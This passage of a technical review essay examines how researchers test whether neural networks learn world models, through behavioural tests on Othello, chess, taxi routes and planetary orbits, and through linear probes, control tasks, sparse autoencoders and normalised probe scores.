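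Both assumptions matter in the example of the vacuum cleaner. Suppose one robot correctly believes that it gets into the kitchen 30 percent of the time, but swaps the meanings of "success" and "failure" in its instructions. Another understands the instructions but believes that the figure is 70 percent. The two make exactly the same choices. If they must choose between "at most five" and "more than five" successes in ten attempts, both choose "more than five", which has a 5 percent chance, over "at most five", which has a 95 percent chance. Their failure rate is about 0.95, so a limit on failure below that rate excludes both robots. In the variant that allows for false models, however, both may be nearly optimal given their own beliefs and their own reading of the instructions. The investigator then needs the assumption about the goal to conclude that the robot has a false belief about the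 threshold.

The same problem arises with the chatbot that says Lyon is the capital of France, because the goal in the prompt may not be the one that best explains its answers. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how an agent will behave in new environments. These bounds limit what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone, even if a world model does guide the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also concerns policies, so evidence from inside a network could still favour one pair of planner and reward function over another, for example if the network computed something like a reward separately from its plans.

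## Behavioural experiments on what a model has learned about its world

Richens and colleagues showed how to recover transition probabilities from the choices of an idealised agent. Experimenters working with real networks usually choose a domain whose rules they know, such as a board game or a street map, and compare the network's outputs with those rules. The easiest measurement is how often the network's top prediction is legal. Most of the networks described here score close to 100 percent, including some that do badly on stricter tests.

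Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain the weakness of this measure with a simplified version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and nobody wins. A program that picks columns at random goes wrong only when it picks a full one. If each column holds 1,000 discs, fewer than 1 percent of positions have a full column, so the program scores above 99 percent without storing anything about the board.

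### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues take a better test from the theory of automata. A deterministic finite automaton is a finite list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each possible token. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. An experimenter can check this using only a network's outputs:

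- After two histories that reach the same state, the network should allow the same continuations.
- After two histories that reach different states, it should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of its differences that are true.

A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed by the model if each token in it had a probability above 1 percent.

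Vafa and colleagues applied the test to taxi routes in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. One transformer learned from shortest paths and another from 91 million random walks. The first found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of starting point and destination. They also tested both versions of Othello-GPT.

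They then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one and let the network continue. The last four columns of the table give the share of routes or games that remained legal throughout. Psychologists have long used new routes as evidence of an inner map. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

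| Network | Same-state score | Precision | Recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

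In both domains, a few detours caused the networks trained on purposeful sequences to fail but barely affected those trained on random ones. Random sequences cover many more of the possible states and include legal moves that no sensible driver or player would choose.

The same-state score is strict. Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations for each pair of histories and failed the pair if the network allowed even one of them after the first history but not after the second. A network that treated the two histories differently on 2.3 percent of continuations would fail about half of all pairs, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5. This may be why the random-walk network scored only 0.50 but completed 97 percent of its routes when detours replaced half of its turns.

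The 1 percent threshold is also a problem because a network trained on championship games should give legal but foolish moves a very low probability, and the test then treats those moves as forbidden. The detour results avoid this problem because a route or game fails only when the network makes an illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real Manhattan. Occasional slips in following an accurate map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes.

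### An opponent that looks for mistakes

A network can handle detours and still have serious gaps in what it has learned. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and checked whether each was sound, meaning that its top choice of move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. In ordinary games, those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time.

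Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play against an opponent that always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This opponent forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67 percent of games, and one that chose the move to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in the harshest detours of 2024, did so in only 52 percent.

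A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust when games began in a familiar way. The strongest opponent beat it in just under 40 percent of those games, but in 86 percent of games that began with 60 random moves. None of the 24 networks was sound. Many also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, which should not happen to a network that relies only on the current position.

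These results weaken the case for the Othello network trained on random games, since a stronger opponent might find gaps that detours missed. They do not show that the chess networks had learned nothing about the board, because soundness fails with a single counterexample, and even an experienced player who once overlooks a pinned piece is unsound by this definition.

### Extrapolating from a few examples

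A network might use a world model for tasks other than the one it learned first. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with what they call an inductive bias probe, which, unlike the probes in the next section, does not read activations. Many functions fit any small set of examples, so a learning method has to favour some over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour functions that depend on the states of that world.

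Their simplest world is a line of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) reports Vafa's comparison with a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. If the frog starts on the first pad, the calls "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next call in a long list of calls.
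2. Toss a coin for each pad to label it 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the network, that is, train it further, on 100 lists of calls labelled according to where the frog ends up.
4. Record the labels it gives to new lists.
5. Return to the original network and repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

If the network extrapolates by pad, two lists that end on the same pad should always get the same label as each other, though that label is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. The labels of lists that end on different pads should agree only by chance. Each property gets a score, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network.

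With two or three pads, the networks did well. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for telling different pads apart. An LSTM, an older design that carries a running record from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. Both networks chose legal calls 100 percent of the time.

For Othello, each whole board was labelled by a coin toss. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A transformer fine-tuned on the same examples from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict 20 million games had improved neither score.

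But the same paper contains evidence that training on games did help with other tasks. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformers to report which colour had more discs. The transformer trained on games was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the one that started from random weights. The game-trained transformer also did better at comparing the halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges.

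The conflict probably arises because coin tosses give unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc. Representing the 64 squares separately then helps a network little, because similar boards are no more likely than others to share a label. When the label is which player has more discs, similar boards usually do share it. The probe therefore measures whether a network treats the board as a single unit, and a network can have a useful model of the squares without doing that. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on the three practical tasks, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96 for accuracy, though they compared only a handful of networks.

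They also looked for what the networks favour instead of the board. Two different boards can allow the same set of next moves, and the transformer distinguished such boards less well (0.46) than boards with different legal moves (0.63). When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the incorrect reconstructions often had the same legal moves as the true board. This is consistent with a network that learned only what it needed to predict moves. But it must have learned more than the current set of legal moves, because boards that share a set now usually have different sets a move or two later.

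### A force law for planets

The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs falling apples and cannonballs. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of force. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Its mean squared error in predicting the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

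They then fine-tuned it on Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points and had the transformer predict the rest. Its forces were poor in both size and direction.

To see what law the transformer might be following, they fine-tuned it on many more systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits, built here from operations such as addition, multiplication, sines and reciprocals. On five samples of data, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they ran the same search on a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, and the search found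 Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which goes further than the evidence. The five samples were random draws from the same test set, and the fine-tuned transformer computes one fixed function on all of them. The five unrelated formulas more probably mean that no short formula fits its predictions, which is still a failure to apply Newton's law.

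The data also limited what any model could learn about the forces. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet moved on an exact ellipse, and its own mass had almost no effect on its path. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which can't be inferred from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the solar-system test so that the mass cancelled out, and by supplying two true values from each system in the larger test. The transformer then mainly had to learn how force depends on distance, and it failed to do so.

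### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this failure. They used a simpler world, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun and the same strength of gravity in every orbit, and changed three things about the transformer.

The first was the form of the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Its embedding starts out random, so before training, bin 3,500 is no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the embeddings had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. In a simplified experiment with D training tokens and V bins, Liu and colleagues found that

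1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a spatial map of the same quality. Giving the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided this problem.

This let small errors in one prediction enter the input for the next, and simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the transformer learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the version with bins for every amount of training data tested.

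The third change was to limit how many past positions the transformer could use. For short time steps, two are enough, because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position, Δt is the time step and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. Suppose that in suitable units a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, with time steps of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.040 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct position to three decimal places. A transformer that has only two positions to work with needs something like this acceleration to predict the third.

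Liu and colleagues then used linear readouts to look for the force and the shape of the orbit in the activations. From the transformer given two positions, they could recover the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). From the transformer given 100 positions, they could recover the ellipse (about 0.998) better than the force (about 0.9). They call the first transformer Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

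Liu and colleagues' recipe would need a further change to work on the original data, where the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity, but at least a third is needed to work out how strongly the star is bending its path. They showed how to get a transformer to compute forces, but did not test whether it can extrapolate them from a few examples, the new task at which the original model had failed.

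### Is Kepler's description a poorer world model?

In a world with one planet and a fixed sun, the two descriptions contain the same information. Anyone who knows the strength of gravity can calculate the ellipse from the planet's position and velocity, and the position and velocity from the ellipse and the planet's place on it. Kepler's description also gives the position a thousand steps ahead in one calculation instead of a thousand. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the transformers given more past positions made better predictions, and by Dennett's criterion their ellipses are as real as the forces.

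The descriptions predict different behaviour when something disturbs the planet. If a collision speeds up a planet on a circular orbit by 10 percent, its new orbit is an ellipse and its year is 42 percent longer. A transformer that computes the force from the last two positions can follow the new orbit as soon as it has two positions from after the collision. One that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would, for a while, fit a single curve to parts of two orbits. If the planets also pull on each other, their paths are no longer exact ellipses, but Newton's law still applies once we add up the pulls.

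Liu and colleagues expect a transformer that computes forces to cope better with radically new situations, though they call this speculation. Even their Newtonian transformer falls short of the top of Andreas's scale, a simulator that can show what would happen if the Sun were five percent heavier. The strength of gravity never varied in the transformer's training data, and it cannot detect a change in that strength from two positions.

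Kepler's description is therefore an alternative to Newton's as a model of the simulated world, though it is a poorer model of ours. Training only on undisturbed ellipses would not lead a transformer to Newton's description rather than Kepler's unless its design favoured Newton's, as the limit of two positions did. Training data that included collisions or interacting planets would provide better evidence, because a network that computed forces would then also make better predictions.

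### World models and understanding

Some philosophers doubt that even a perfect simulator would understand what it simulates. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) take a world model to be an internal record of objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. They use three cases to argue that having one does not amount to human-level understanding.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after they fall. Someone places 641 dominoes in its input stretch and sets off a chain that tests whether the number is prime. One domino would fall if the machine found a divisor, but it stays standing. The fact that 641 is prime explains this better than a simulation of every domino, which could predict the result but explain it only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either.

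The second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that checking every step of a proof is not the same as understanding why the steps come in that order. Someone who understands a proof can also pick out the key idea and summarise the strategy. The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Following Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that a person who can picture the jumps doesn't understand the theory unless they also know that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

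An obvious answer is to include "641 is prime" among the states of the world model. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can be as abstract as we like, anything can count as a world model and the idea can't be refuted. A conference reviewer called their argument circular because they define world models narrowly and then conclude that such models are too narrow.

The reviewer has a point, since a specific claim about an abstract state can still be false. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require investigators to choose the model M and the permitted readouts before they examine the network. If M is whether the number of dominoes is prime, a network may or may not have it. Primality is also useful for prediction. Someone who knows what the machine computes, and that 643 is prime, can predict immediately that the same domino will stay standing when the input stretch contains 643 dominoes. Primality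 is therefore a real pattern in the dominoes, as a glider is in the Game of Life.

Gupta and Pruthi argue more convincingly that finding low-level states in a network, such as the state of each disc or domino, is not evidence that it represents anything more general. They deny that a world model is enough for understanding, but not that AI systems can understand things. Another reviewer wondered whether a network might hold the law of gravitation in its weights without being able to state it as a formula. The planetary experiments offer a way to test this, because a network that held the law in a usable form should be able to predict forces after seeing only a few.

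### Tests of large language models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained for the purpose. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on the same-state test, because it often accepted a new clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. In 2025 they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

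Researchers in 2026 have more often tested agents that can experiment and write programs. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) had agents try to work out a hidden automaton by asking either whether it accepts a particular sequence or whether a proposed automaton is the right one. They found that the agents sometimes made non-trivial discoveries but were far less reliable and efficient than classic algorithms designed for this task.

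Agents have done much better in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules players must discover for themselves. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on agents that write their world models as programs, cites scores on the public games of 98.97 in July 2026 and a perfect 100 in September. Developers can study the public games in advance, so these scores may overstate how well the agents would do on unfamiliar games. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with the view that systems built on language models cannot learn how a new environment works. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* describes an agent, SciExplorer, that investigates unknown physical systems in a similar way. This is closer to how scientists find laws than guessing forces from ten numbers is.

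When an agent writes its world model as a program, we don't have to infer that the model exists, but we still have to check it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) matches the states and actions of a generated model with those of a reference model, then compares their behaviour over at most three transitions. Differences in naming do not affect the result, but splitting one state into two can. Comparing at most three transitions may also miss errors, because two states may behave alike for many moves before they differ, as the Connect Four example shows.

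Other experiments have language models predict the next state directly. *From Word to World* does this in five text-based environments and also examines whether the predictions help agents act. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated worlds with several players. In one condition, Sol receives a manual of the game's rules. If a manual greatly improves a model's predictions, the model's errors without it probably came from not knowing the rules rather than from being unable to apply them.

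Current agents can thus build and use explicit models of at least some new environments. This ability doesn't establish what their networks have learned about the world from text. An agent that writes and runs a program could succeed even if the network's own predictions failed the same-state test, just as a person with no sense of direction can navigate with a paper map.

### Limits of evidence from outputs

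All the tests of a network's implicit model compare it with states that the experimenter has chosen. Vafa and colleagues could check whether their Othello networks grouped boards by legal moves because they had thought of that possibility. If a network divides its domain in a way that nobody has considered, its scores will be low, but they won't show how it divides the domain. Everyday language has no agreed list of states to start from.

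A network can also score low because of how it has to express what it has learned. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a network may contain information about the board that 100 examples with arbitrary labels are not enough to bring out. High scores can overstate what a network has learned, since a large enough lookup table would pass any finite test.

Even good predictions may not reveal how a model makes them. Liu and colleagues' two transformers both predict ordinary orbits well, but one computes forces and the other fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues could tell them apart only by reading their activations.

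## Reading world states from a network's activations

The linear readouts that told Liu and colleagues' two transformers apart are examples of probes, small models trained on a network's activations. To make one for Othello-GPT, researchers run the network on many games, record the 512 numbers that some layer produces at the latest move, and label each record with the true state of one square. They then fit a matrix W with three rows of 512 weights, so that

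p = softmax(Wx)

gives good probabilities for black, white and empty when the activations are x. Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns, and the final score comes from games that played no part in fitting it. This is a linear probe. The usual nonlinear probe multiplies x by one matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

### Control tasks

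A high score may be due to the probe rather than the network. In an extreme case described in Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), a probe as powerful as Othello-GPT could extract the moves from the activations and work out the board from scratch. Measuring how much information the activations contain doesn't solve this problem. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues noted in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that no layer can contain more information about a quantity than the input does, and in Othello the moves already determine the board.

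To estimate how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had probes learn arbitrary labels. Suppose a probe labels words by part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains how to build the control. Researchers give each distinct word a random tag, so that "walk" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang then define

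selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe scored 97 percent on the real task and 95 percent on the control, it might have succeeded mostly by memorising. Memorisation would be a much less likely explanation if it scored 70 percent on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones at labelling parts of speech, but more selective. They also found that one layer of ELMo, an early language model, gave about the same accuracy as a random representation but much higher selectivity.

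Selectivity also has problems. Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is hardly comparable to part-of-speech tagging. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probe was applied to a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, and a network may get a low selectivity score because it keeps words clearly distinct.

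*Excess Separability* (2026) describes the present consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control, and that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. Othello-GPT provides a good example of a failed probe.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. On the network trained on random games, their best linear probe was wrong 20.4 percent of the time and their best nonlinear probe 1.7 percent. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time.

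As a control, they probed a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. On this copy, the best linear probe had an error rate of 26.7 percent and the best nonlinear probe 25.4 percent. The nonlinear probe's extra layer therefore barely helped unless the network had learned from games, which is good evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board state by itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this comparison for checking that a world model is learned. Li and colleagues concluded that if Othello-GPT represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one.

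Nanda suspected that the probe was combining simpler features that a linear probe could find. He noticed neurons in the network that were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. The pattern is the same on every move if we describe discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

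With these labels, a linear probe in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* was right 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for linear probes with the original labels. A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compute a sum such as

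am + bt + c.

The two cases in which the disc is black give a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two in which it is white give a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both pairs average c, so no choice of a, b and c can put both black cases above a threshold and both white cases below it. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t, and Nanda thinks the 2022 probe had learned to do this.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted this before anyone found the linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg expected a genuinely nonlinear one.

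### Whose categories?

A probe can only sort activations into the categories its labels provide. If nobody had thought of "mine" and "theirs", researchers who trusted only linear probes would have concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". People watching a game see two colours, but the network predicts moves for both players. Because both players follow the same rules, representing pieces as "mine" and "theirs" lets the network use one method for finding legal moves instead of two.

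Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the labels "black" and "white" into "mine" and "theirs", but a linear probe can't. So if we follow Li, Viégas and Wattenberg in fixing a class of simple readouts, and choose linear ones, Othello-GPT has an accurate model of which discs are the current player's but not of which are black. This result depends partly on our choice of readout, but it also reflects how the network works, since Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found some attention heads that gather information only from the current player's earlier moves and others that gather it only from the opponent's.

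They don't think there is always a fact about which categories are natural. They imagine a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. If the later layers divide by that value to compute the force, the second description makes the computation easier to explain. However, a probe trained on either quantity would not show whether they do this division.

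### Comparing networks without board labels

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to predict two moves at once, the error rate rose to about 3 to 6 percent.

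They then ran pairs of models on the same games and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into the other's. They fitted the map using matched positions from 1,000 games in one version and no matched examples in another. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and high similarity between the models' features. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

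This conclusion seems too strong, because Yuan and Søgaard compared activations from the last hidden layer, just before each model's prediction. Models that predict nearly the same legal moves should have similar activations there whether or not they represent the board. The study does show that very different architectures arrive at similar results. Comparing earlier layers would be a better test of whether they also use a representation of the board to reach those results.

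### Looking for the board without labels

A sparse autoencoder also works without labels. It approximates a network's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where the d's are directions that it has learned, b is a constant, and most of the f's are zero for any given input. Each direction with its f is a unit of the autoencoder. If Othello-GPT represents each square separately, one might expect to find units that mean "D5 is mine" or "C4 is empty".

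In a 2024 experiment cited in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), linear probes on a small Othello network could accurately detect 180 facts about whether a square was empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent. Only 9 of the 1,024 units in an autoencoder trained on the network's activations accurately detected any of these facts, and all 9 detected empty squares, which doesn't require keeping track of flips. Changing the autoencoder's design and moving to an earlier layer raised the count to 33. The network was less well trained than the original Othello-GPT, and its top choice of move was illegal about 5 percent of the time.

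The autoencoder could still have preserved the board state despite the low count. Suppose one unit is active only when D5 and D6 are both mine, and another only when D5 and C5 are both mine. Neither is a good detector of "D5 is mine", since each misses many cases, but whenever either is active we know that D5 is mine. With enough units like these, we can reconstruct the board even though no single unit represents the state of a square.

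Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, use two measures of how well an autoencoder's units capture facts about the board. Coverage is based on the best single unit for each fact. Board reconstruction combines all the units that are right at least 95 percent of the time when they are active. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders each on Othello and chess, and found units for complicated facts, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. They acknowledge that both measures depend on which facts people think to look for. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) finds that autoencoders give a more robust picture of Othello-GPT's features than linear probes, which mainly detect features that help with classification.

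The count of 9 is a problem for anyone who expected an autoencoder to reveal the network's own parts, including single squares. It is less of a problem for someone who accepts a board description because it is useful, since the linear probes remain just as accurate. Autoencoders are also penalised during training for using many units at once, so they may use one unit for a common group of discs where a person would list the discs separately.

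### Rules and illegal moves

All these readouts concern the state of the board, but what people mean by a world model also includes the rules for how that state changes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg came closer to the rules by training a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, reached up to 97 out of 100. But detecting which discs flipped on a given move doesn't establish whether the network represents the rule for flipping them.

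Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules in Othello-GPT's responses to illegal moves. They divided these moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without enclosing any of the opponent's discs, and making a move that would have been legal only for the other player. Linear probes on layer 5 separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished the three kinds from one another.

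They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next,

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖,

where z(t) is the list of activations at move t, and compared each step with the usual length at that point in a legal game. Steps tended to be unusually short after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, a detector based on this pattern gave the illegal one a higher score about 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Applying the detector to the units of one type of autoencoder raised this to about 75 percent.

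Othello-GPT's activations differ after legal and illegal moves, but this is weak evidence for a transition model. Training had already rewarded Othello-GPT for telling legal moves from illegal ones, so it is not very surprising that later activations contain the same information. A transition model would also have to produce the right new board after a legal move. The probability Othello-GPT assigned to illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58, so whatever it learned about the rules works less well near the end.

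### Floors and ceilings

A network with random weights is a useful control, but it doesn't show how much of a probe's score the input would give away to a simple method. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two others. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach using a simple description of the input, chosen in advance. The ceiling is the best score possible using the whole input. The normalised score is then

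U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The score is 0 if the probe does no better than the simple description (the floor) and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Garg calls the distance between the two the headroom.

In Othello, Garg's fullest simple description of a square includes whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how many moves ago. It amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A predictor that uses this description is right 80 percent of the time about black, white and empty, though only 64 percent of the time on occupied squares. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty was right 74 percent of the time, so

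U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

For mine, theirs and empty, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scored 0.986:

U = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81),

which Garg, working with unrounded figures, gives as 0.92. A score of 74 percent looked like partial success but was worse than ignoring flips altogether, while the probe for mine and theirs recovered nearly everything that flips add.

Garg also trained one linear probe on the simple description and the activations together. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs.

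The normalised scores depend heavily on the choice of floor. If the simple description includes only the square's position and the number of moves so far, the floor falls to 0.62 and the linear probe for black and white gets a respectable 0.33. A description that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor above 0.80 and lower every normalised score. U is therefore a fraction of what a particular simple method leaves unexplained, and no choice of method is neutral.

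Garg's summary is slightly too critical of the original Othello study. Li and colleagues based their claim on nonlinear probes, and Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white scored 0.89, which gives a U of 0.45. But Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had used, and describes the result as a lower bound. Putting their 98.3 percent accuracy into the formula with the same floor gives a U of about 0.9. This comparison is rough because the games and positions weren't identical, but the 2022 claim still seems to hold.

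Another of Garg's experiments shows why the ceiling is needed. He trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Results differ partly through sampling error, whose size is given in the transformer's input, and partly because the effect itself varies between studies, by an amount the transformer has to infer. A probe for the total weight that the studies should receive had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data but only 0.40 on data with more sampling error. R² fell because the new data contained less information about the total weight, not because the transformer's representation had become worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score was therefore 0.63/0.81, or 0.78, before the change and 0.31/0.38, or 0.82, after it.

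### Places, dates and truth

Garg applied the method to several well-known claims about large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places, and the dates of people, works and news headlines, from Llama-2's activations at the end of each name. Tegmark and Samuel Marks had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Garg computed the floors for coordinates and dates from short strings of letters in the names, and the floors for truth from letters and words in the statements.

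Nobody can estimate the ceiling here, because predicting where a city is requires knowledge that its name doesn't contain. Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score, and a better simple predictor might raise the floor, so the normalised scores are approximate. In the table, scores for places and dates are R² and those for truth are accuracies. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters for places and dates and 13 billion for truth, and the larger one has 70 billion.

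| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe, smaller / larger model | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Dates of headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
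| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Truth of negated translations, after training on cities | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |

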